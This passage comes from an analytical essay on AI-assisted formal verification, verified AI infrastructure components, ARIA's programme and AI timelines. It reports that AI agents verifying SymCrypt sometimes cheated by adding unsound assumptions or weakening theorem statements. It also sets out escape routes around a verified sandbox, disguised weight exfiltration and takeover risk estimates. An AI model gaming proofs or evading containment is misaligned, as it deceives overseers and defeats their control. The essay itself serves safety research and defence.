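One of the bugs found through proof was in a function that compares two lists of numbers. It should return 255 if the lists match and 0 if they don't. The function collects the differences in a number d, subtracts 1, shifts the result right by 8 bits and keeps the last 8 bits. If the lists match, d is 0, the subtraction wraps round to a long row of ones, and the answer is 255. But if d is 257, the answer is 1 instead of 0. The function should have shifted by 16 bits. The mistake could have made the encryption scheme return a value that depended on a secret. Other methods can find such errors too. Microsoft's ordinary testing independently caught another of the bugs, and an outside audit caught a third.

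Early in the project, Ho and colleagues needed about six months to verify one layer of a single algorithm. By September 2026, an agent could formalise, implement and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. Including the review, that is roughly 17 times faster, for a bigger job. They reasonably decline to put a number on the benefit of AI, because their other tools improved over the same period.

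One estimate puts the cost of AI verification at a few dollars per line of code, while the work on the seL4 kernel alone cost just under $350 per line. At $3 a line, all 16,700 lines would cost about $50,000. That seems to cover the AI bill but not the salaries of the experts who built the tools and reviewed the specifications. The AI bill is also falling. On seven hard proofs, Claude Opus 5 was about 2.8 times faster and 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.8, and it was the only model tested that finished all seven in single sessions.

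In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Code agents had verified part of the messaging service Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes proofs of Signal's core cryptographic protections that go down to machine instructions, so a compiler bug cannot undermine the result, whereas one could with SymCrypt. The agents proved, for example, that someone who steals today's keys cannot read old messages, and that a conversation becomes secure again after a temporary theft.

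The proofs covered less than the headlines implied. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents worked on a small command-line program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one chats. Their proofs left out key generation and assume that nobody can break the underlying encryption. As a check, the researchers put two old bugs back into test copies, and the system proved that each one violated a security theorem. That is reassuring, because a specification that was too weak would have let the bugs through.

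The project took four weeks. AI Founders' *Agenti DeepMindu napsali 6,5 milionu řádků důkazů pro Signal* (2026) reports a team of five, so the human effort was at most 20 person-weeks, about a fiftieth of the effort behind seL4's proof and tools. But this comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the team started from earlier verification work on Signal, much as HACMS started from seL4, and because it omits the cost of computing, which Google would not disclose.

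| | seL4 (2009) | SymCrypt (2026) | Signal (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 8,700 lines of C, minus start-up code | 16,700 lines of Rust | A small compiled program that uses Signal's library |
| Property | The code matches its specification | The code matches published standards and never crashes | Messages stay secret and authentic, under stated assumptions |
| Human effort | About 20 person-years, including tools | Now a few days of review per new algorithm | At most 20 person-weeks |
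| Cost | Under $350 per line for the kernel alone | A few dollars per line | Undisclosed |

Encryption software is well suited to proofs because the programs are short and their requirements precise. Larger and messier software is harder. Aeneas cannot handle Rust programs that run several tasks at once, as most of the software that serves a large AI model does. In slides on software verification presented in June 2026, Lean (2026) acknowledged a more general problem: proof assistants could not yet turn code and specifications into statements to prove at scale.

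Progress since then has been quick. In October the security companies Zellic and V12 published a proof about everything a Linux process does while running one compiled program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes it is the first of its kind. The companies used frontier AI models with expert guidance.

Forecasters can no longer learn much from small exercises. In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested AI models on 423 specifications, each requiring a program and a proof. GPT-5.4, working as an agent allowed 50 model calls per specification, solved 95%. Yao concludes that researchers need harder tests drawn from modern code.

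### Theorems and deployed code

AI's results in mathematics are more spectacular, but they are not a track record in software verification. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. A theorem is finished once Lean has checked a proof of a correct statement of it. A proof about a program also has to account for the processor the program runs on, and someone has to repair the proof whenever the program changes. Engineers may well disagree about what a secure server must do, too, whereas mathematicians agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem says.

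AI's mathematical skill carries over to software. One algorithm in SymCrypt draws random numbers until it has enough acceptable ones, and it isn't obvious that this process must end. Starting from a published argument that it must, an AI agent wrote a 1,400-line Lean proof in less than an hour.

A Lean check also needs some care when an AI wrote the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run further tests on AI-written proofs before relying on them, and notes that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's papers. The SymCrypt agents sometimes tried to cheat by adding an unsound assumption or weakening the statement they had to prove. So people still have to read the theorem statements, even if they can skip the proofs.

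AI agents were very good at finding bugs in Lean's own checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how, in response, Claude wrote a new checker and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision from an expert. The expert then used AI to translate the checker into Rust and prove that the translation follows the same algorithm, so that a bug in one language's compiler is unlikely to affect both versions. Lean released both checkers in October, about two months after its developers published their reports on the bugs.

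Proof size may be a harder problem. One mathematical proof in Lean already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of rechecking proofs with independent checkers does not scale that far. Proofs about software could reach the same limit soon, since the small Signal program alone needed about 6.5 million lines.

### Who checks the specification?

Ho and colleagues could keep their specifications short because standards bodies had already done the hard part. They condensed more than 25,000 lines of published text and some processor manuals into about 2,800 lines of Lean. They laid out the Lean so that a reviewer could compare it with the standard almost line by line, and they ran it on official test data. Like Intel's specification for arithmetic, theirs still leaves out what an attacker could learn from the program's timing.

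Most software has no such standard. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that checking specifications is now the main bottleneck, because only the user can say whether a specification is right. Even a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] is ambiguous. The user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that repeats.

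Experts also miss errors in specifications. Lahiri gives the example of an AI-written specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with each listed once. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required every shared element to appear in the result. The first Dafny specification for absolute value had the same kind of error.

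Software can catch some of these errors. Suppose a tester knows that the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 should give 2, 3. A tool can replace that answer with wrong ones, such as the empty list, and count how many the specification rejects. The flawed specification accepts the empty list, which reveals the error. Another tool, TiCoder, shows users examples where candidate programs give different answers and lets them choose the answer they want. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

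Both methods need somebody who knows the right answer to an example. An engineer usually knows it for a sandbox that should never send data to the internet, but there may be nobody who knows it for advice from a general AI system. AI can write more specifications for such a system, but nobody yet has a good way to tell which are right.

### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, in *Prediction*, forecast that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Kleppmann argued that for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, so skipping the proofs made sense. AI makes proofs much cheaper, and it produces more code than people can review, which makes proofs more valuable. Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move to writing specifications, and then to the culture change needed for people to realise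 that the methods have become practical.

The first half of this forecast has held up well. When Kleppmann wrote, experts still had to guide AI through proofs, but within a year Ho and colleagues were delegating most of that work to agents. Jane Street's decision to hire a verification team suggests that the economics have changed for at least one company.

In June 2026, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made bolder predictions, giving each of these a chance of over 80% by the end of 2027: correct versions of the C compilers Clang and GCC, a Linux without memory errors, and a whole verified chip. He added a caveat about AI-written specifications. The caveat matters less for Linux than for the chip, because freedom from memory errors means much the same thing for every program.

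Money probably wouldn't prevent the Linux result. If Linux has 30 million lines of code, a proof at $3 a line would cost about $90 million, which a large technology company could afford. But the $3 figure comes from Rust code. Most of Linux is in C, which lacks the rules that let Aeneas avoid reasoning about memory, and Linux also does many things at once. The project would be nearly 2,000 times the size of the SymCrypt work, and little more than a year is left. Over 80% therefore looks high for Linux, although thousands of agents could work on it in parallel and models are improving fast.

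In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. The US military's slow adoption of formal methods after HACMS fits their argument.

The evidence from SymCrypt is mixed. Its engineers had to consider US government certification, which assumes that a cryptographic library has a stable, C-like interface. They plan to keep the certification by accepting some loss of speed from the Rust compiler. But the researchers verified some code that Microsoft had already deployed, so nobody had to persuade a product team to adopt a new component. If agents make it routine to verify existing code, which Fisher and colleagues advised against in 2017, an organisation could skip much of the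 integration that delayed CompCert. The verified code was also generally faster than the C code it replaced, which removes another old objection.

Larger systems will still need proofs that fit together. According to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, proofs from one set of tools rarely combine with proofs from another, and researchers have produced dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of C and similar parts of the software stack. An AI developer might have one proof about its encryption and another about its operating system, yet be unable to use them to prove anything about the whole server.

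### Correcting a historical lag

Suppose a past lag lasted L years, and AI speeds up a share f of it by a factor of s. If the parts happen one after another and the rest doesn't change, the new lag is

L(1 − f + f/s)

If AI-written proofs speed up half of a 12-year lag tenfold, the new lag is 12 × (0.5 + 0.05), or 6.6 years. Even if proofs became instant, the lag would still be 6 years, because the other half would be unchanged. The table gives the new lag in years for other values.

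| Share of the 12 years that AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 10.5 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Half | 9.0 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Three-quarters | 7.5 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

Once AI makes proof work ten times faster, further speed-ups save little more time, and the savings depend mostly on how much of the delay was proof work. For a first deployment, that share was probably less than half. CompCert took 3 years to reach a public release, about a quarter of its total time to first deployment. seL4 took 14 years, 5 of them between first funding and a finished proof. A tenfold speed-up of those 5 years would cut the total to 9.5 years.

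AI-written proofs would speed up demonstrations much more than deployment. Of the 22 person-years that went into seL4's design, code, proof and tools, the proof took 11. If calendar time followed effort, a tenfold speed-up of the proof alone would cut the project from 5 years to 2.75, and speeding up the tools as well would cut it to about 11 months. Many more impressive demonstrations are therefore likely in the next few years, but they would not be a sign that deployment will follow as quickly.

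AI may also speed up other parts, so each part needs its own factor. Suppose 6 of the 12 years went to proofs, 4 to specifications and integration, and 2 to certification and purchasing. If AI makes proofs ten times faster and specifications and integration twice as fast, but doesn't change the rest, the total is 0.6 + 2 + 2, or 4.6 years. The factor of two is a guess, but it matters more than the exact speed of proof writing. The formula also leaves out the time before anyone decides to start, which cheaper proofs can shorten, as they did at Jane Street.

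For the behaviour of general AI systems, AI-written proofs shorten the delay only a little. Redwine and Riddle's 17-year average gave a date of 2041. The missing pieces are a world model and a specification, so writing proofs might account for only a tenth of the wait. Writing them ten times faster would save about a year and a half. If AI also doubled the speed of everything else, the date would move to about 2032. That would require AI to make progress on defining safe behaviour and modelling the world, and the proofs about SymCrypt and Signal provide little evidence that it can do either.

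## Whether partial payoffs arrive before full adoption

A proof about how general AI systems behave may be many years away, but partial payoffs could come sooner. A partial payoff is a lower payoff level, or a proof about one component, that reduces AI risk by itself. For example, one AI company might run its agents in a verified sandbox that no other company uses. Such results can come long before wide adoption. seL4 was in defence products by about 2018 and was still far from widely used eight years later.

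A demonstration rarely reduces risk by itself, because a published proof doesn't stop attacks until somebody runs the verified software. First deployment is therefore the lowest level that reduces risk directly.

*AI Security Priorities* argues that partial coverage is worth having because securing only the parts of a system that people can formally define still substantially reduces the ways an AI agent could exploit it. This holds if the agent can't easily bypass those parts, and how easily it can do so varies a lot between components.

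### Candidate components

In May 2026 ARIA, the British public funder, issued a £20m call for researchers to build verified security software. The call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives examples of components and lists the assumptions each proof would need. The table includes two of these components and three candidates that are close to other current projects.

| Component | Threat | What the proof would show | What it leaves open |
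|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime for AI agents | A hijacked agent reaches files or tools it should not have | The agent can use only the access it was given | Harm the agent does with that access |
| Output checkpoint | A dangerous output skips the safety checks | Every output passes through every check | Whether the checks recognise harm |
| Inference server | One customer's data leaks into another's answers | The server computes exactly what the model defines | What the model itself does |
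| Vault for model weights | A foreign state steals the model | Data crosses between partitions only as the rules allow | Insiders, and theft through permitted outputs |
| Firewall for infrastructure | Hackers reach a power grid over the internet | Only authorised devices can connect | Stolen or wrongly issued credentials |

In the agent runtime, an agent starts with no access. It needs an unforgeable token for each file, tool or website, and it can give other agents only the access it already has. In ARIA's example, an attacker has taken over the agent, so the proof doesn't depend on the agent behaving well. But an agent with one token for reading a confidential file and another for sending email can send the file to a stranger without breaking any rule. Somebody still has to decide which combinations of tokens are safe, and an agent with very few tokens can't do much.

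The output checkpoint has a similar limit. ARIA calls its guarantee structural, meaning that every output goes through the checks, but the proof doesn't cover how good those checks are. If a filter fails to recognise instructions for making a weapon, the verified system will release them. The guarantee is still useful, because without it an attacker can find a route that bypasses even a very good filter.

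Inference, the process of running a trained model to answer requests, is a more surprising candidate because the software is large and complicated. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to build a verified inference server. Donaldson points out that such a server has an unusually clean specification, since a language model computes its next piece of text as a mathematical function of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the text so far. If W stands for the weights and xᵢ for customer i's text, the server has to satisfy

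outputᵢ = f(W, xᵢ)

No other customer's text appears on the right-hand side, so a server that satisfies the formula cannot let one customer's text affect the content of another's answer. The team doesn't need a separate proof of this isolation. But fast servers don't compute f separately for each request. They process many customers' requests together and reuse stored intermediate results when two requests begin with the same words. The team has to prove that these shortcuts never change an answer.

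The formula doesn't cover response time. If the server answers faster when someone else has just sent the same opening words, a user can learn something about that person's request from the response time, even though every answer is correct. The formula also takes the model as given, so verifying the server doesn't make a dangerous model any safer.

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres that could withstand the most advanced state hackers. The design divides the computers into partitions and connects them with verified protocols and with data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. The model's answers must still leave the data centre. If the weights take up one terabyte and the approved channel carries one megabyte a second, a program that could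 disguise the weights as ordinary answers would get all of them out in less than 12 days. At ten kilobytes a second it would need over three years, so limiting the rate of output could matter as much as verifying the protocols.

The firewall was the leading idea of David Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's programme. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to rely on dedicated wires but now send much of their data over the internet. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control might find it harder to take over if the grid were hardened far beyond what ordinary threats justify. The essay concedes that people want secure infrastructure anyway, which makes this payoff easier to fund but less distinctive as a contribution to AI safety.

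In a June 2026 study for RAND, a US research institute, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving also examine the wider question of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) opened that question to public debate. RAND has also funded a practical test, described in Galois' *High Voltage*. Galois and the company Math, Inc. are working together to verify real infrastructure code with AI, on the theory that AI can reduce the work from person-years to person-days. Galois acknowledges that it has not yet shown the approach works on the millions of lines of old C code that infrastructure relies on.

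### ARIA's change of plan

When ARIA launched its £59m Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024, it wanted powerful AI to act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks a proof first. It did not set out to build firewalls. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that this was the only acceptable way to deploy it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications among the intended uses.

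A toy version of the energy case shows how a gatekeeper would work. Suppose an AI-designed controller has to keep a grid's frequency within 0.5 hertz of its target, and let d be the current deviation. In the world model, the controller halves the deviation every second while outside disturbances add or subtract at most 0.1 hertz. The AI system submits the controller with a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a simple program can check. Here the certificate is the claim that a deviation of at most 0.2 hertz will stay that small:

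if |d| ≤ 0.2, the next deviation is at most 0.2/2 + 0.1 = 0.2

The gatekeeper checks this line, confirms that the grid starts within 0.2 hertz of its target and that 0.2 is less than 0.5, and approves the controller. Finding a certificate for a real grid run by a neural network would be very hard, but the gatekeeper only has to check it.

ARIA planned to give £18m to a single non-profit organisation to develop AI for this work under strict security. ARIA listed 1 October 2025 as the application deadline. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that the programme would more likely than not reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested cancelling the competition at once, and the chief executive agreed.

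Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than Dalrymple had predicted for that date, so general models would probably learn to write specifications and proofs without ARIA's help. ARIA therefore moved the £18m, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to tools that those models could use.

Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that the programme turned to making society more resilient because an international consensus on using gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the original plan allowed for the possibility that AI with dangerous capabilities would not become openly available, a hypothesis ARIA now considers false. A gatekeeper cannot restrain someone who downloads a model and runs it without one.

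Both of Ammann's reasons affect the forecast. Faster AI progress makes proofs easier to produce, but it also brings the deadline closer, and Dalrymple said shorter timelines meant the programme had to make an impact sooner. The lack of consensus is an adoption problem because a gatekeeper works only if nearly every developer of powerful AI uses it, while a firewall protects whoever installs it. ARIA in effect gave up a payoff that required wide adoption to pursue several that didn't.

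The change also moved the programme towards a different reference class. Its theory work looks like academic diffusion. ARIA funded 22 projects, most of them at universities, to produce a roughly dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. The cybersecurity work is a mission programme modelled on HACMS, whose founding manager, Kathleen Fisher, is now ARIA's chief executive.

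Each cybersecurity team has a budget of £2.5m to £3.5m, typically for two to four people and a lot of computing. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component. A red team, which has watched the work throughout, then attacks the component for a week, and the cybersecurity team spends another week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. The work ends in November 2027, which leaves time for at most eight cycles. One week of attacks is much less than the six weeks that the HACMS vehicles faced, and the red team must attack several components at once. ARIA expects the red team to use AI to make up some of the difference.

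By late 2026 the programme had mostly produced foundational work. In August, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 7 theory projects as closed and 15 as still active. A team led by the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. In cybersecurity, ARIA was funding eight projects, more than the three to six teams it had planned for, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first of these projects could start in September, which put the first red-team week in mid-October on ARIA's schedule. Donaldson wrote in November that Keystone had only recently begun. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the agency was still inviting new teams to apply until the end of October.

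None of this is a first deployment yet, more than two years after ARIA's programme began. HACMS had a drone ready for its red team after 16 months. The comparison is a little unfair to ARIA, since its cybersecurity call is only six months old, but a forecaster who counts from May 2026 should also record the gatekeeper as an attempt that ARIA discontinued. Otherwise a successful firewall in 2027 would make the whole programme look like a three-year success, and the record would leave out the harder goal.

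### Objections to provable safety

Critics such as Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubt that proofs can protect people from the worst AI risks. They object that nobody can write a specification of harm, and that a proof is about a model of the world, which may differ from the world. Both problems are worst in open-ended settings, such as advice that could help someone make a biological weapon, because biologists have nothing close to a complete model of how a genetic sequence leads to disease.

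Ammann's thesis partly answers the objection about harm. A specification can limit how much an AI system adds to a risk. If a grid has a 1% chance of a major blackout each year without AI, the specification might allow at most 1.1% with it, so nobody has to define a perfectly safe grid. Ammann also wants tools that help people notice what they have left out of a specification, and ways for the affected groups to decide together which risks are acceptable.

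This works for a blackout because people agree on what a blackout is. It doesn't help much with general advice, since "harm from this conversation" has no agreed meaning and nobody can measure how often such harm would have happened anyway. Ammann lists eliciting and combining people's preferences among the programme's open challenges, so the reply is better read as a research plan than a solution.

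Steve Omohundro, who argued for provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark in 2023, accepts that no proof about a model can prevent every physical failure. He replies that designers can limit how likely failures are and how much damage they do. In the toy grid, for example, the model does not predict the disturbances, but the certificate holds for any sequence of them up to 0.1 hertz. A cautious designer could allow for larger disturbances, but the guarantee would then be weaker or the controller more expensive.

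The reply fails if conditions go outside the allowance. If a power station suddenly shuts down and shifts the frequency by 0.8 hertz, the deviation passes the limit within a second and the certificate doesn't cover what happens next. Ammann proposes a monitor that compares events with the model and a backup controller that can take over. The monitor would catch a slow drift, but it might detect a sudden shock only after the damage was done. The designer also has to anticipate the right kinds of disturbance, which is much harder if people are trying to defeat the system.

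These objections are weaker against proofs about components. The specification for an agent runtime covers access to files and tools, not harm, and the specification for the inference server is a formula. Writing either one doesn't require a theory of human values. People can still make mistakes in them, so Donaldson recommends testing specifications as well as reviewing them.

Donaldson's career is useful evidence here because it included a decade away from most of this field. Formal methods struggled to scale beyond small programs. Around 2014 Donaldson began experimenting with fuzzing, which means running software on many random inputs to see what breaks, and it became Donaldson's main work over the next decade. Fuzzing found real bugs in programs with millions of lines, and developers fixed them. Donaldson returned to large-scale proof only because AI models had become so good at it by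 late 2025. Any partial payoff from proof should therefore be compared with what the same money would achieve through fuzzing, which is available now. The case for funding proof is stronger where an attacker needs only one remaining bug.

The gap between model and world does affect component proofs, mostly through hardware. According to ARIA's call, manufacturers usually describe a processor's behaviour in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and ambiguities are discovered when two processors behave differently. A proof about machine instructions depends on somebody's mathematical interpretation of those documents. But engineers designed the processor to follow a description, and they can correct either one when the two disagree. The gap is therefore a set of fixable problems for component proofs. It is closer to a fundamental obstacle for proofs about biology or society, because nobody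 designed a human cell, for example, to follow a specification.

Outsiders also need to know that a proof applies to the system being run. An AI company could publish a sound proof about one version of its sandbox and run another, by accident or on purpose. Ammann counts this among the unsolved problems, since a regulator who cannot inspect the running system has little reason to rely on the proof.

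### Attackers who go round the proof

Even a correct proof about the right component does not stop an attacker who was going to use a different route. Suppose there are three ways to break into a power company. Finding a software flaw costs £10,000, tricking an employee costs £50,000 and bribing an insider costs £1m. A proof that removes the software flaws raises the cost of the cheapest attack fivefold. But if tricking an employee costs only £5,000, sensible attackers would already be doing that, and the proof would not raise their costs.

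AI is making software flaws easier to find. According to ARIA's call, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. As this continues, more attackers will prefer to exploit flaws, and removing them will become more valuable. But AI can also write convincing messages to employees, so tricking people may get easier too.

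ARIA limits its claims to what it calls "pure cyber", attacks that work only by sending data to software. It excludes deception, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers, and physical side channels, such as measuring a chip's power use. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, and that a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. That sum seems to assume that attackers who lose one route will give up. A rough correction is

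share of damage prevented = a × u × (1 − s)

where a is the share of damage that comes through the flaws a proof removes, u is the share of exposed systems that use the verified software, and s is the share of blocked attacks that succeed by another route. If a is 35%, u is 20% and s is 50%, verification prevents 3.5% of the damage. Universal adoption would raise this to 17.5%. These are generous figures for one component, because a covers every software flaw, and an attacker who wants to cause a blackout can look for a company that has not upgraded. ARIA's answer is that defenders who no longer have to worry about software flaws can spend more on the other routes, which would lower s over time.

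The same reasoning applies to an AI agent in a verified sandbox. The agent could still get around the sandbox by persuading an operator, hiding instructions in permitted outputs or exploiting the hardware. A company can block some of these routes by limiting the agent's access and the number of people it talks to, but it has less reason to do so once it trusts the proof. A partial payoff could therefore do more harm than good. For example, if managers let the agent use email because the sandbox is verified, they may add more risk than the proof removed.

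Adoption also matters differently for containment and for hardened infrastructure. If five companies have AI systems capable of escaping and one uses a verified sandbox, the risk from the other four is unchanged. The sandbox is most useful while very few companies have such a system and nobody can download one. A secure grid or water system helps its owner whichever AI system attacks it, including an openly available one that no developer controls. But there are far more utilities than leading AI companies, and many run old software that they cannot easily take offline to replace. ARIA therefore favours components that an operator can add at the edge of an existing network, where a small verified program can shield a large unverified one from outside attack, though not from an attacker already inside the network.

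## Combining the classes into a forecast under short timelines

If the deadline is five years away on average, a verified component for AI infrastructure has roughly a 38% chance of reaching its first deployment in time. On the faster timeline that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in November 2026, the chance is closer to 18%. Both figures are illustrative, because the class weights, the lags and the deadline are all open to dispute.

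### How closely each class resembles AI safety

Six features probably explain most of the difference in speed between the classes. The table scores each class and the two kinds of provable safety work on these features. A "delivery date" is a date somebody has promised to meet, not the deadline set by AI progress.

| Feature | Academic diffusion | Mission programme | In-house team | AI infrastructure | General AI behaviour |
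|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delivery date | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Money concentrated on a few teams | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Components or tools ready at the start | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreed specification | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verifiers control the code | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Active attackers | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

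Some of these scores are debatable. AI infrastructure gets a "yes" for its delivery date because ARIA's cybersecurity teams must finish in November 2027, but most other work on AI infrastructure has no such date. It gets only "partly" for control of the code because those teams don't own the AI companies' servers. A company that verified its own servers would score "yes". For general AI behaviour, a developer owns the model and can retrain it, but can't rewrite it to make a proof easier, whereas Microsoft could do this with its driver interface.

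We can compare two columns by counting "no" as 0, "partly" as 1 and "yes" as 2, then giving each feature 2 points minus the difference between the columns' scores. A perfect match would get 12 points. AI infrastructure gets 11 points when compared with mission programmes, 8 with in-house teams and 4 with academic diffusion. General AI behaviour gets 4, 3 and 7 respectively.

Adding up points treats the features as interchangeable, but the other features can't make up for a missing specification. More money or a firmer date can make up for missing tools, but without a specification there is nothing to prove. The 4 points that general AI behaviour shares with mission programmes come entirely from the features for attackers and control of the code, so they don't justify expecting a schedule like that of HACMS.

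### Lags by payoff level

The next table lists the lags in years, counted from first funding or the start of the project. A blank means no case exists.

| Payoff level | Academic diffusion | Mission programme | In-house team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 3 (CompCert) to 5 (seL4) | 1.3 to 4.5 (HACMS) | Within 5 (Intel) |
| First deployment | 10 to 14 (CompCert, seL4) | Cases without dates | 1 to 5, mostly for finding bugs |
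| Routine use in one organisation | 20 (seL4) | | 2 to 9 |
| Wide adoption | More than 22 (seL4) | More than 13 (HACMS) | |
| Full guarantee for general AI | | | |

The table omits Redwine and Riddle's 17-year average because they measured from the appearance of an idea, years before anyone funded a project. It also omits Astrée, which took 3 years to reach deployment, because Airbus was already waiting to use it.

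First deployment is the level to forecast, since it is the lowest one that reduces risk directly. Only the academic class has good dates for it, and the middle of that class's range is a lag of 12 years. For a mission programme, a lag of 5 years assumes that the programme runs as long as HACMS did and that a customer starts using the result soon after it ends. The US military's record suggests this is optimistic. For an in-house team, 3 years is the middle of the range for a first useful result, but most of those results were bug reports, and Intel's proofs took up to 5 years.

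The bottom row is empty because nobody has produced a full guarantee for a general AI system, so there is no historical lag or success rate to enter.

### How soon the deadline could come

The best-known measurements of AI progress come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can check the answers. In January, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

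In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year.

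The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Lean can check a proof, but assessing a specification takes judgement, so AI will probably keep improving faster at proofs than at specifications, which favours components whose specifications are already clear.

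Several people have questioned what METR's chart shows. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times could still move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

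Naam (2026) makes a more serious criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's models achieve on the company's real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world ability grew as fast as the chart shows, it would lag the chart by about a year and a half. Naam argues that it is growing more slowly, so the lag would be longer.

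Horizons are also hard to convert into a deadline. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that nobody knows what horizon an AI system would need to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

More direct evidence comes from how much AI already speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The assessment is hard for outsiders to judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

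That estimate was the biggest reason for a new forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved their forecast for one of their main milestones from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that change this quickly can give only a rough deadline.

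Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, has similar expectations. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) describes a lecture in which Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the risk is near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. A week after the lecture, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Christiano put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%.

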